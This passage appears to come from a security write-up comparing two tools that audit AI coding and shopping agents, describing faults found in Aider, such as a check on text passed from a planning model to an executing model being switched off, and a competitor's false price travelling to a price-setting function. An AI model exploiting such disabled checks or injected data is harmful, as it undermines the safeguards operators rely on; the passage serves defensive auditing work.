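Two of the Aider faults could pass a review that only checks whether a safeguard exists. In the README case, Aider asked the user to confirm the request but never checked whether the address was internal. In the other case, one model planned a change and passed it to a second model to carry out. Aider had a check for text entering the second model, but the code switched it off for this handoff.

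AgentLens can also miss different faults on different runs. When run five times on Aider with the same map, it found seven faults in four runs and eight in the other.

### Configuration faults that both tools can miss

Neither tool would be enough for the shop's template. Agent Audit doesn't follow data from one function to another, so it can't trace a competitor's false price from the reader to `set_price`. AgentLens is designed to follow such a path, but it tests an agent with its safeguards in place, so it could easily miss a fallback that takes effect only when Docker stops.

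Excessive permissions are even harder for both to detect, because the project's files may contain an account's name and password but not its permissions. None of AgentLens's 12 published faults concerns an account with too much access or a server without a login, although the details of the other 32 aren't public. To find out what the shop's company account can do, the reviewer has to check its permissions in the database and the mail service.
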